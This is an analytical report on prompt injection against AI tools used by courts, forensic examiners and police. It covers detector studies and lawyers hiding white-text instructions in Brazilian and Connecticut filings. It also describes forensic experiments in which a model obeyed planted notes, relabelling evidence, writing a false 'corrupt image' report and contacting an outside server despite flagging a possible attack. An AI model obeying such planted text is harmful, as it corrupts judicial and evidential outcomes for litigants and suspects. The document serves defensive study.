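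Some LLM judges also fail when the text contains no hidden instruction. The review describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which near-empty answers, some only a punctuation mark, passed in up to 80% of cases. Part of a high attack success rate may therefore come from a poor judge rather than a powerful attack.

All these rates come from models of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Li tested eight products as their makers offered them in October 2026, using text that contained a false claim instead of an instruction. One file was a compliance report with a hidden statement that the company held a security certificate. Li asked four chat assistants to summarise the file and gave a similar everyday task to four coding agents, which can run programs to inspect a file. Li counted an attack as successful if the answer repeated the claim without mentioning anything odd.

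The AI systems repeated the hidden claim in 52 of 80 trials, or 65%. Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot each repeated it in all ten of their trials, and ChatGPT in none. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also repeated it in all ten, while Anthropic's Claude Code did so in only two. So OpenAI's chat assistant resisted the claim better than its coding agent, while the reverse was true for Anthropic. The tasks weren't identical, but the software around a model probably matters as much as the model.

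A false claim doesn't always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which eight models reviewed computer code with a claim in its comments that someone had already audited it. These claims made no significant difference to the models' verdicts. This may be because a model reviewing code can check the claim against the code itself, while a model summarising a report may have nothing to check the report's claims against. The same is true of a model summarising one party's appeal without the rest of the case file.

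Li's results show that hidden text still reaches current products and changes their answers. They don't measure how often the same products would follow a hidden order. That rate could be lower, because training a model to resist orders in documents wouldn't apply to a plain false statement, which contains no order.

### How often detectors miss

A court could run a detector on each filing before the model reads it. Shi and colleagues tested three detectors on their machine-written attacks. According to a review by Al Masoud and colleagues, the detectors missed between 40% and 100% of these attacks, although a summary table in the review gives a minimum of 70%. Both figures are for text that a computer had tuned to look natural, so they are little guide to how often a detector would miss a clumsy instruction in white type.

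Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested Meta's PromptGuard detector on simpler attacks. Given only the extracted text, it caught 25% of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions. They then built a detector that also used the file's structure, such as where the text sat and how it was drawn. This detector missed two of the 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. Structure alone worked badly, so the improvement came from combining structure with text.

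The detector's test was easy in one respect, because the same programs had produced both the training files and the test files, all of them one-page documents. When its training included no attacks that spell out a message with initial letters, the detector ranked a file containing one above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

Planted instructions are harder to detect in legal documents, because lawyers write in commands. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven detectors on 510 public contracts and 683 private ones. Two detectors flagged every public contract before anyone had planted an instruction. The smallest version of PromptGuard flagged none, but it missed nearly every attack. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best detector caught 31.5% of the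 planted instructions in the public contracts.

The detectors missed instructions partly because the documents were long. One detector recognised three of four blunt instructions when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. Seven of the eleven detectors also gave an instruction a lower score when it openly addressed an AI system, although that should be a warning sign. None detected planted text that falsely claimed authority.

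General-purpose models did far better when Heimann and colleagues asked them to look for planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 always scored the altered contract above the original and raised no false alarms. In a cheaper setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the contracts and Opus checked whatever it flagged. This caught 90% of the planted instructions in a sample of the private contracts, again without false alarms. All three researchers work for Ivo AI, which appears to sell contract-review software, and they planted the attacks themselves.

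On public contracts, the best specialised detector is well below the two-in-three detection rate needed for a 10% fine to make a 20-point attack unprofitable. The two Claude models together exceed that rate on private contracts. But Heimann and colleagues measured only whether a model finds a planted instruction when asked to look for one, not whether it would follow the instruction while summarising the contract.

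## Attempts found in Brazilian and American courts

### The Parauapebas labour court

In May 2026, a worker's claim against his employer in Parauapebas made hidden instructions in court filings national news in Brazil. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, his two lawyers hid text in the filing asking AI to treat the claim lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. Galileu, the labour courts' AI tool, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it.

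Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior fined the lawyers on 12 May. *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom*, an online account of the case, reports that he fined them for an act against the dignity of justice, an offence in Brazilian procedural law that resembles contempt of court. The fine, about R$84,250, goes to the federal government, not to the employer. The judge also notified the regional labour court's disciplinary body and the Pará bar, which suspended both lawyers for 30 days.

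The lawyers say they wanted to mislead any AI the employer's lawyers might use, and the wording of the instruction supports them to some extent. The opposing party, rather than the judge, normally challenges a party's documents, so an instruction not to challenge them makes more sense if it is meant for whoever writes the defence. That would still be cheating, and the explanation made no difference to the fine.

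### The Superior Tribunal de Justiça

Eight days later, on 20 May, the STJ ordered a police inquiry and an administrative investigation. Its technicians had found filings with hidden commands among the court's own cases, Correio Braziliense reported. In the same week, a group of lawyers from Brasília visited the offices of four STJ justices to report 11 suspect criminal cases, according to GZH, a newspaper in southern Brazil. The cases came from São Paulo, Mato Grosso do Sul, Minas Gerais and the Federal District. The lawyers listed the pages where they had seen signs of hidden commands and also complained to the CNJ.

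GZH reported that the STJ had already judged these 11 cases. If so, the hidden text did not stop the court from judging them, but whether the text affected how the court handled them is unclear.

The court says that the hidden text had no effect. Herman Benjamin, then its president, said that specific commands built into STJ Logos stop such tricks from working. The court added that its security layers had neutralised the attempts and that it would now record them in the case files. These are the court's claims about its own product, and built-in commands only make a model less likely to follow a litigant's hidden instructions. Running Logos on each filing with and without the hidden text, then comparing the drafts, would give better evidence.

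By 11 November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) in the magazine Veja. Justice Luis Felipe Salomão told the magazine that all the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud. Forty is a small number for a court of this size, about one filing for every 12,700 cases it received in 2025, but it includes only the filings in which someone found hidden commands.

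### Two cases at the Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), dealt with hidden commands twice within a week. The two cases are easy to confuse because Justice Alexandre de Moraes took part in both.

In one case, a Black public servant had obtained a post at the Minas Gerais prosecution service through a racial quota, ahead of a candidate from the general list. The state's courts annulled her appointment, finding that the post had originally been reserved for a person with a disability and should have gone to the general list when no such candidate was available. Her lawyer appealed to the STF.

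The lawyer put identical hidden text in two places in one of his filings, as Macia (2026) confirmed for the newspaper Gazeta do Povo in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. Under a heading about strong arguments for granting the appeal, he set out his case in more than 400 words and suggested the outcome. The STF's technology office found the text and alerted the chambers of Justice Cristiano Zanin, who says he doesn't use AI to analyze cases.

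The lawyer had already admitted hiding the text. He took personal responsibility, called the step improper and said his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted out of anguish because the lower courts had not examined his point. That may well be true, but it explains only why he wanted the argument read, not why he hid it. He could have put it in visible text on the first page of the appeal, where the other side could answer it. Most of the hidden text seems to have been ordinary argument, so he gave up little by hiding it and could have gained little even if the attempt had worked.

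The STF began voting on the matter online on 25 September. Zanin and Moraes voted to fine him two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also notified the bar and the federal prosecution service, which can decide whether to investigate.

The other case is a criminal one against a person accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when a crowd stormed Brazil's Congress, presidential palace and Supreme Court. Moraes fined the defence lawyer R$5,000, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026). This lawyer said that a colleague had handed him the finished document. A different lawyer, in a different case, made the plea of anguish.

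### A suspension in Rondônia

In the state of Rondônia, a judge found hidden commands in a filing and described them in a public decision. The president of the state bar, Márcio Nogueira, suspended the lawyer from practice before the court's formal notice arrived. Rondônia Dinâmica reports that he acted on his own initiative, citing the seriousness of the facts and the public attention. The suspension is a precaution and doesn't settle whether the lawyer did anything wrong. The bar also opened a disciplinary case, and its state council still had to confirm the suspension.

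Nogueira said the bar was judging only the alleged use of hidden means to interfere with a judicial decision, not lawyers' use of AI. That distinction is sensible, but a suspension before any hearing is severe when the person may turn out to have copied a contaminated template. The judge found only that the commands could have influenced systems that a court might use, which leaves open whether any AI read the filing.

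### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In November 2025 Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would start using prompt injection against the AI tools that courts were adopting. According to Mondaq, he called the question a thought exercise and said he hoped he was wrong. Eight months later, someone tried such an attack in Connecticut.

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, had sued New York Bariatric Group, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. A court clerk had denied his request for a default, which is a ruling against a party that has missed a required step. On 24 July 2026 he filed another motion for default. In tiny white type at the top and bottom, he asked any AI model that read the motion to agree with it and to treat the clerk's denial as an error that needed correcting. He put a shorter version of this text in a second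 filing.

Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without any special software. He was reading the filings on paper when he noticed unusual white space, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing and warned the parties against concealing text. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that Elliott hid text again on 3 and 4 August. These later messages weren't attempts to influence a ruling. One was a greeting in which Elliott hoped nobody could see it, and another linked to a video. QLS Proctor calls the video a horror film, but 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* identifies it as a scene with the vampire Nosferatu from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

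No AI read the motion, because Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings and Spader worked from a printed copy when he denied it. He does use AI for other tasks. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes him as saying that he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas decision and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities.

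Spader ruled on 6 August in case AAN-CV-25-6066141-S. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper filings to the clerk's office. The lawsuit continues, and Elliott may still use AI to write his filings if he checks what it produces. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

#### The "audit" defence

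Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some orders in his case had contained only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading what he filed. He said the text in the second filing was a copying mistake and the later messages were jokes.

In a fuller argument to 404 Media, he said the instruction could only go undiscovered, if the court used no AI, or confirm that the court did use it. He suggested that it was hard to see the abuse in either case.

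His complaint about one-word orders is reasonable, because a litigant who receives one can't tell whether a judge, a clerk or a program read the motion. But his instruction was a poor way to find out, since he would have learnt almost nothing from either ruling. If the court had granted the motion, an AI might have followed his instruction, or the judge might have agreed with him. If the court had denied it, there might have been no AI, or one that ignored the instruction.

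A proper test asks for something harmless that is unlikely to appear by chance. According to *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026), Spader mentioned a professor who did this by hiding a trap word in an exam, which exposed the students who had used AI. Elliott instead asked for the ruling he wanted.

Elliott's argument also leaves out the worst result, in which an AI tool obeys the hidden text, nobody notices, and he wins a motion he should have lost. He was wrong about what would happen if the court used no AI, because the judge found the text anyway. Judge Spader said Elliott was free to address AI in plain, visible words, and took his decision to hide them as evidence of a malicious purpose.

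#### The test on ChatGPT

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against him. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it answered that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This is mildly reassuring at best, because it involved only one product and one motion, which a human judge had also rejected. Without a second run on a clean copy, nobody can say whether the hidden text moved the answer in Elliott's direction. ChatGPT was also a favourable choice, since it was the only chat assistant that resisted hidden claims in Li's tests.

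A model's explanation of its own answer is also weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards in reply to a question. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only when the reporters asked about it. A clerk who asked only for a draft ruling might never have learned of the text.

### The comparison with a secret message to the judge

An *ex parte* communication is a message from one side of a case to the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid it, with some exceptions, because each side has a right to answer whatever might affect the decision. Spader compared Elliott's hidden text to such a message. In the passages that Berman quotes, Spader starts from the idea that a filing is addressed to both the court and the opponent, who must be able to trust that what they see is what the filer wrote. A second message, addressed to a machine, breaks that trust.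 He also asked readers to imagine a party who arranges for an automated agent to talk covertly to a juror during a trial.

Comparing hidden text to an improper letter to the judge works well when the court uses AI, because the opponent would be answering the visible motion while something else influenced the result. Hidden text is worse in that a judge who receives a letter can show it to the other side, while a judge who reads a slanted summary doesn't know there is anything to disclose. However, the opponent also has the file that contains the hidden text, which makes it milder than a letter in that respect. 404 Media downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and found the hidden passages without help.

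The comparison fits badly if the target was the opponent's AI, as the Parauapebas lawyers claim, because the instruction would then be a trick on the other side and not a message to the judge. Spader's ruling doesn't depend on the comparison, though. He objected to an instruction meant for any tool a reader might use, and he named opposing counsel among those readers.

### Punishing an attempt that could not work

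Elliott's instruction could not have worked because there was no AI for it to influence, but Spader punished him anyway. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, comparing it to a concealed lie that the intended victim never reads. The Parauapebas judge likewise treated the offence as complete on filing.

A court that waited for proof of harm would hardly ever punish anyone for hiding text in a filing. It would have to show that the text changed a summary and that the summary changed the ruling, but a successful attack can look exactly like an ordinary mistake by the model. This is a reason to punish attempts even when, as here, the defendant lost nothing and the judge would have denied the motion with or without the white text.

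The lack of harm affected how Spader treated the conduct. Kumar and Kumar quote him as saying that the first attempt might have earned a "no harm, no foul" sanction. But Elliott tried again after a warning, which called for a firmer sanction.

### The legal grounds

Connecticut had introduced a rule on AI in court filings only in June 2026. It requires people to verify what AI produces, because the courts were worried about invented citations. The rule doesn't mention corrupting what goes into an AI system, as Elliott had done, so Spader relied on older duties. Anyone who signs a filing in Connecticut certifies that it is made in good faith, and everyone who appears in court has a duty to be candid with the court. A court also has *inherent authority*, a power to protect its own proceedings even where no specific rule covers the conduct.

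The decision contrasts Elliott with a lawyer whom the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned in June over citations that AI made up. Bush and Gray explain that Spader thought that lawyer was careless but Elliott acted intentionally. They expect a lawyer who hid instructions in a federal case would face sanctions under Rule 11, which governs what people certify when they sign a filing, and under the profession's duties of candour and fairness. People who aren't lawyers don't owe those professional duties, but they are still subject to the court's inherent authority.

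Brazilian judges have three grounds to choose from, which CIJMG sets out in order of gravity.

The mildest is bad-faith litigation, under Articles 80 and 81 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It applies to anyone who misrepresents the facts, uses a lawsuit for an illegal purpose or acts recklessly in it. CIJMG thinks hidden commands meet all three conditions. An illegal purpose is easier to show than misrepresentation, which looks like the weakest of the three claims because a command to a summariser needn't state any fact about the case.

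A judge can also fine someone for an act against the dignity of justice under Article 77, which CIJMG likens to contempt of court, but only after warning the person. CIJMG suggests that the judge issue an order asking the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt and stating the consequences if it does. This gives a lawyer who unknowingly used a contaminated template a chance to check and say so.

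The Parauapebas lawyers may have two arguments against the fine. If the judge didn't warn them first, they can say he skipped a required step. They can also cite paragraph 6 of Article 77, which exempts lawyers from the fine and leaves their punishment to the bar. The same paragraph may help explain why the STJ, in its September case, fined a municipality instead of the lawyer who signed its appeal.

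The most serious ground is procedural fraud, a crime under Article 347 of the Penal Code. A person commits it by artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person during a case to mislead the judge or an expert. CIJMG argues that a hidden command alters the state of a document in the case. A defence lawyer could reply that the crime is meant for tampering with something that already exists, such as a crashed car, and that a newly written appeal has no earlier state to alter.

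The aim also matters for this charge. The Parauapebas lawyers said they meant to mislead the employer's lawyers. If that is true, they weren't trying to mislead a judge or an expert. They were fined despite this explanation, but it could be a good defence to this charge.

### How the penalties compare

The table lists the penalties whose amount or form is known. The dollar figures use the exchange rate at the time of the Parauapebas decision.

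| Case | Who was punished | Penalty | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas labour court | Two lawyers, jointly | R$84,250, plus 30-day suspensions by the bar | 16,000 |
| Court in Paraíba | Lawyer | R$32,800 | 6,200 |
| STF, 8 January case | Lawyer | R$5,000 | 950 |
| STF, civil-service case | Lawyer | R$3,242, on the votes of two justices | 600 |
| STJ, municipality's appeal | The municipality | 10% of the claim | Depends on the claim |
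| Rondônia bar | Lawyer | Provisional suspension | No fine |
| Connecticut Superior Court | Self-represented plaintiff | Must file on paper | No fine |

The size of these fines has little to do with how bad the conduct was. The Parauapebas fine is 26 times the one that Zanin and Moraes voted for, even though the civil-service lawyer had hidden 400 words of argument twice in the same appeal to the country's highest court. The amounts differ mainly because the Parauapebas judge took a percentage of a large claim, while the justices chose a multiple of the minimum wage.

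Courts also do not consistently punish deceit more heavily than carelessness. In one of the earlier cases in CIJMG's note, a federal court fined a lawyer in Londrina 20 minimum wages for filing laws and precedents that AI had invented. That was ten times the fine in the civil-service case. In New York in 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz had to pay US$5,000 for citing fictitious precedents in *Mata v. Avianca*, while Elliott paid nothing. CIJMG treats invented citations as negligence and hidden prompts as fraud, so one would expect larger fines for hidden prompts.

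Spader's sanction was meant more to prevent a repeat than to punish. He called it the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. The law firm Alston & Bird agrees that filing on paper prevents future prompt injections, because the tactic is inherently digital. Elliott disagrees. He told 404 Media that light-grey text could survive if the clerk scans the printed page.

He has a point, because OCR software might still read faint grey letters that a busy person misses. Paper rules out the easiest ways to hide text but leaves a few difficult ones. It is also practical only for an occasional offender, since no court could go back to paper for everybody.

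American patent law has a harsher remedy than a fine. An applicant who deceives the patent office can end up with a patent that no court will enforce, and Bush and Gray think hidden text aimed at an examiner's software could lead to this. But whoever challenges the patent would normally have to prove that the office would not have granted it without the deception. Spader's approach avoids the need for that kind of proof.

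### Attempts that nobody notices

These cases came to light when Galileu flagged one passage, the STF's technology office found another, and a judge in Connecticut noticed a blank space on a printout. Checks like these are more likely to catch clumsy attacks. Hundreds of words in white type leave a large gap on the page, but a single line in a margin leaves almost none, and an instruction in ordinary black type on page 180 of an attachment leaves none.

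The known cases therefore can't show how often such attacks succeed. Suppose litigants had planted hidden instructions in 50 filings at the STJ, and the court found 40 while the other ten had no effect. The success rate would be zero. If they had planted them in 1,000 filings, and the court found 40 while 200 of the others slanted a summary, the success rate would be 20%. The court would know of 40 filings in both cases, so it couldn't tell from them which rate was correct.

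The known failures are also weak evidence of how well AI resists attack. No AI processed Elliott's motion or, by Zanin's account, the civil-service appeal in his chambers. In Parauapebas, Galileu's filter worked, but it held the passage back before the model could read it, so the model wasn't tested. The STJ's filings would be better evidence because Logos may have processed some of them, but so far the public has only the court's statement that they did no harm.

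A court could estimate how many attempts it has missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. For a court, two teams would search the same archive without sharing results. If one team finds 40 contaminated filings, the other finds 11, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 11 ÷ 8 = 55

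If only 2 are on both lists, the estimate rises to 220. The STJ can't put its own figures into this formula because the Brasília lawyers counted cases while the court counted filings, and the court had the lawyers' list long before its own count reached 40. The estimate would also be too low if both teams looked mainly for white text, since both would miss the same cleverly hidden instructions.

Even an exact count of attempts would not show how many succeeded. To find out, the court would have to rerun its AI on each contaminated filing, with and without the hidden text, using the same model and instructions that produced the original draft. Someone would then have to judge whether the difference could have changed the decision. The court can do this only if it knows which decisions its AI helped to prepare, and some courts in the CNJ's survey kept no specific record of that.

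## Seized devices and police records

The hidden messages in Brazil and Connecticut were in documents written for a court. People write most of what is on their phones for friends, family and colleagues, often long before the police take an interest, so a seized phone is good evidence. But a suspect who expects a search can add a few files in advance, and the police will take them to the laboratory with everything else.

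According to Breitinger and colleagues, the suspect in a forensic examination often controls most of what the model reads, only the examiner's questions and software come from a trusted source, and the examiner has to read the suspicious files too. Most computer security is designed for a company that trusts its own documents, treats outside material as the exception, and deletes or quarantines anything suspicious.

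The usual safeguards for digital evidence don't help much. When the police copy a disk, they calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the data since the police copied it, but it doesn't show whether the suspect tampered with the data before then.

### From search aid to autonomous agent

How much damage a planted file can do depends partly on the model's job. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish four roles, in order of increasing autonomy:

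- A search aid (R1) turns the examiner's questions into commands for existing forensic software and may pass on the results.
- A triage tool (R2) summarises long chat logs or picks out the files worth reading.
- An interpreter (R3) reasons about the content, for example to reconstruct a timeline or describe a photograph.
- An autonomous agent (R4) plans an analysis and runs the forensic tools itself, with little supervision.

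The harm planted text can do also depends on the model's permissions. If the model can only read files, the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. If it can also write files, run programs or reach the internet, the text may affect the examiner's computer or alert somebody outside the laboratory.

A wrong answer from an AI tool can do harm by itself. An examiner with 200,000 messages uses a triage tool because nobody has time to read them all. If the tool leaves out the ten that matter, the examiner may never see them. Breitinger and colleagues worry most about the final report, because everyone later in the case relies on it.

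### Five ways to interfere with evidence

Breitinger and colleagues sort attacks into five techniques by following a piece of evidence to its reader, which may be a person, an ordinary program or a model. They ask whether the evidence still exists, whether the reader finds it, whether the reader can process all of it, and how its content affects the reader.

| Technique | Traditional example | Example aimed at a model |
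|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Wiping a phone before the police arrive | None, because a wiped file is gone for every reader |
| Hiding | Encrypting a file | Saving a message as a picture when the model reads only text |
| Obstruction | A file that crashes the forensic software | More material than the model can take in at once |
| Modification | A forged chat log | A false location in a photo's metadata |
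| Injection | A file that exploits a flaw in the forensic software | Text that the model obeys as an instruction |

Most of these methods are old. Even prompt injection has a precedent in attacks that exploit flaws in forensic software, such as those the messaging service Signal published in 2021 about Cellebrite's phone-examination products. Unlike those earlier attacks, a prompt injection can be written in ordinary English.

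The same text can be an injection aimed at the model and also be hidden from a human examiner. Suppose a PDF on a suspect's laptop contains an instruction in white text for the model to ignore a certain spreadsheet. The model can read the instruction, but the examiner sees a blank page. The two problems need separate remedies, because showing the examiner the extracted text would reveal the instruction but wouldn't stop the model from following it.

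### Why a false claim is harder to detect

Developers have some defences against planted instructions. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction together with a document, and flags the document if it stops the model from following that instruction. Breitinger and colleagues point out that such a detector misses a document that contains a false claim but no instruction.

A suspect might take a photograph in Leeds on the night of a burglary there, then change the location stored in the file to Glasgow. A model that reconstructs his movements would then place him in Glasgow. The model would have done exactly what the examiner asked, so a detector that checks whether it disobeyed instructions would not flag anything.

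Software that flagged every false statement on the phone would not help much either, because phones are full of lies, boasts, jokes and wrong guesses, nearly all of them unrelated to the investigation. Working out which false statements matter is a large part of the investigator's job.

The best protection is to compare the claim with something the suspect couldn't alter, such as the phone company's records. The scene in the photograph might also conflict with the metadata, for example by showing a Leeds street sign. Breitinger and colleagues think a model could be the only reader able to detect such a conflict, because examiners don't routinely compare a photo's metadata with the scene. But the model may also accept the metadata without reporting the conflict.

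A false claim, such as a fake location, can corrupt a timeline, but it can't make an agent write a file or contact a server. An attacker who wants the agent to take actions like these has to include an instruction, which is riskier.

### Three demonstrations

Breitinger and colleagues tested both kinds of text on an agent that examined disk images, which are complete copies of a disk. They connected Autopsy, a widely used forensic program, to gemma-4-12b, a small model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model could search and read the case files but not change them. In each experiment, the researchers planted notes in plain, visible text.

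In one experiment, two photographs of rhinoceroses stood in for incriminating pictures. A note beside them, presented as the output of an image classifier, labelled the animals as triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model's answer was no.

The model can process images, but it couldn't check the note against the photographs because the connection to Autopsy delivered every file as text. When the researchers gave it access to the photographs, it reversed its answer and flagged that the note contradicted them. This change worked for only one of the two models they tried it on.

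The model's first answer also cited the note as the source of the new label. An examiner who read that the model had relabeled two rhinos as dinosaurs because of a text file would surely check the photographs. But a real suspect would choose a more plausible label, and an examiner with thousands of pictures might not check.

In another experiment, the notes led the model to save a false error report on the examiner's computer, describing the disk image as corrupt and its data as unreliable. The researchers had given the model a separate tool for writing files, which they consider a plausible choice because Autopsy's connection gives an agent no way to save its findings. An examiner could refute the report by rechecking the image, but a colleague who found it months later might believe it.

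The last experiment made the model contact an outside server. In a real case, that signal could warn a suspect or an accomplice in time to empty an online account. The researchers had again added the tool the attack needed, here one that fetches web pages. The attack would fail on the many forensic computers that have no internet connection.

Before making the connection, the model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, then complied anyway. Written reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts, but the run shows that a model can identify a possible attack and still comply with it. A laboratory therefore can't rely on that identification alone for protection.

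#### How far the results go

These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work. Each reported result comes from a single live run with one small model, compressed to use less memory, rather than a commercial forensic product.

In wider testing, all three attacks also worked on a larger model from the same family. The false label worked on one other model, and the file and network attacks worked on two others. The attacks worked less often on larger models. Many attempts failed simply because the model never opened the note.

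An attack on the examiner's computer therefore has to get past several obstacles. Suppose the model opens the note half the time, obeys it in 40% of those cases, and has the necessary permission in 30% of laboratories. The attack then succeeds 6% of the time:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why the false label is the more worrying result. Producing one requires no special permission, so the last factor drops out and the success rate rises to 20%. Disconnecting the computer from the internet and restricting what the agent can write would protect the computer, but the agent could still give a false answer.

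Better models could raise or lower these odds. A more capable agent is more likely to recognise a trick, but it also searches more thoroughly, so it is more likely to find the note.

Permissions are a weaker safeguard than they look. By default, the examiner must approve each action the software takes, but there is also a button that approves everything. Many people would press it after dozens of requests to open harmless files.

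### Police tools in England and Wales

The person using a police tool may also be the one attacking it. Calder and colleagues describe four kinds of attack that a user can type into an LLM-based tool. The user can override the developer's instructions, get around the model's safeguards, make the model reveal its instructions, or make it reproduce private data from its training or from other people's conversations.

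One risk Calder and colleagues describe involves automatic redaction, which removes sensitive details from documents and images. A user might get the tool to reveal which kinds of information it removes, then change the list to leave a protected witness's address visible or black out a sentence that helps the defence. Calder and colleagues don't report a case in which this happened.

Another example involves tools with fixed prompts, such as one that turns an interview transcript into a statement. The developer fixes the prompt so that the tool treats the same material the same way for every officer. An officer who gets around it could ask for a firmer account than the witness gave. If she said that the man "had something in his hand", the tool might write that he had a knife, and she might sign the statement if she was tired.

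A tool that lists what the prosecution still has to prove would help officers ask better questions, but it would also show a dishonest officer what to add to the police record.

The defence can look for signs of interference, though none is conclusive. Calder and colleagues suggest that a long series of drafts could look like police influence on the witness, and that if nobody recorded the prompts, a court may ask whose version of events the statement gives. Statements from several officers could also come out nearly identical, which would let a defence lawyer suggest collusion. Honest officers might produce the same patterns, because the tool writes in one style and people often need several drafts.

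Keeping the drafts would help settle such questions, but it takes time. In the Hertfordshire trial of the statement-writing tool ADA, the police had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which meant more work for them and for prosecutors.

#### When a court might exclude the evidence

Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows a judge to exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. The judge considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence.

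Calder and colleagues mention section 78 in connection with leaks of sensitive information, not deliberate tampering, but tampering with a redaction tool can cause a leak. If an officer alters the tool so that it exposes a witness's identity, and she then changes her account out of fear, the defence could argue that her evidence is no longer reliable enough for a fair trial.

The argument for excluding a tampered statement is more direct. If the recording shows that the witness never mentioned a knife, the defence can say that the police obtained the statement by putting words in her mouth. A judge might still admit the statement, deciding that it is enough for the defence to play the recording and question the witness about the difference. Excluding the statement wouldn't necessarily exclude the recording or stop the witness from giving evidence in person.

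A suspect who planted the text himself has less to gain from section 78. If he pointed out that a hidden instruction had corrupted the police summary of his messages, the judge might exclude the summary, but the prosecution could still present the messages themselves.

Many cases never reach trial. According to official figures cited by Calder and colleagues, 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. A defendant may plead guilty because a false statement makes the case look hopeless, and a lawyer then has no chance to challenge the statement at trial.

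Exclusion is also less effective in a magistrates' court, where over 90% of criminal cases finish. A Crown Court judge can send the jury out while deciding whether to admit a statement. Magistrates decide that themselves, and if they exclude the statement, they must judge the defendant as if they hadn't read it.

### AI-drafted police reports in the United States

Some police officers in the United States already use AI to write their reports. A report can determine whether a suspect stays in custody, and it may also have to justify the officer's own conduct. An officer who used force has a reason to describe the other person as threatening, and one who searched a car without good cause has a reason to invent a cause. Officers could lie in reports long before AI, but a drafting tool can help them word the lie convincingly, and they can blame the tool for false statements.

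Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, warns in *Your officers are already using AI for reports* that AI tends to produce stock phrases such as "I feared for my safety", which state a conclusion without the facts behind it. In a use-of-force case, that phrase can be central to the officer's defence. An officer might leave it in by oversight, or use it dishonestly without having to type it.

#### How an officer shapes the draft

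Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a transcript and then into a draft report. In 2025 the digital-rights group EFF found that the software used only the audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) advises officers to describe events aloud while the camera is running, because the software can't include anything that wasn't spoken.

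This advice is sensible for an honest officer, but a dishonest one can use it to add false claims to the evidence. If he says aloud that a driver smells of alcohol, the draft will probably include it. The video may show that the driver wasn't swaying, but it can't show whether the driver smelled of alcohol.

The officer can also type or dictate extra details for the software to include in its draft. According to Axon's guide, the system doesn't store these additions. The system's log shows that the officer added something, but not what. An officer can even produce a draft from typed or spoken notes alone, and then there may be no footage to check it against.

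The software can also introduce serious errors by itself. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on an old case. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on the recording that there were no threats. The officer testing the tool caught the mistake. In a live case, the false sentence would have helped the prosecution, and nobody could have told from the report alone whether the officer or the software had invented it.

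#### What courts have done

On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drink-driving after seeing his car travel at over 100 mph. The trooper's report ended with a note that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to generate it. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the man because he couldn't tell how much of the account the AI had written. Fenzel said he could not decide without the trooper's original account whether there was probable cause, the reasonable basis for suspicion that the law requires.

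Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that Fenzel said the prosecution could still go ahead despite the decision. Prosecutors later charged the man. No evidence suggested that the trooper or the AI had invented anything. A representative of the trooper's department said its rules require officers to check every draft against the video.

Later in November, Fenzel considered a report that an officer in Gilbert had written with Draft One. He found no probable cause for the most serious charge, an assault, because the report didn't show a threat of immediate injury. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the report limited weight because it included so little information about the AI's contribution. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* quotes the Gilbert police as saying they knew of no other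 commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns.

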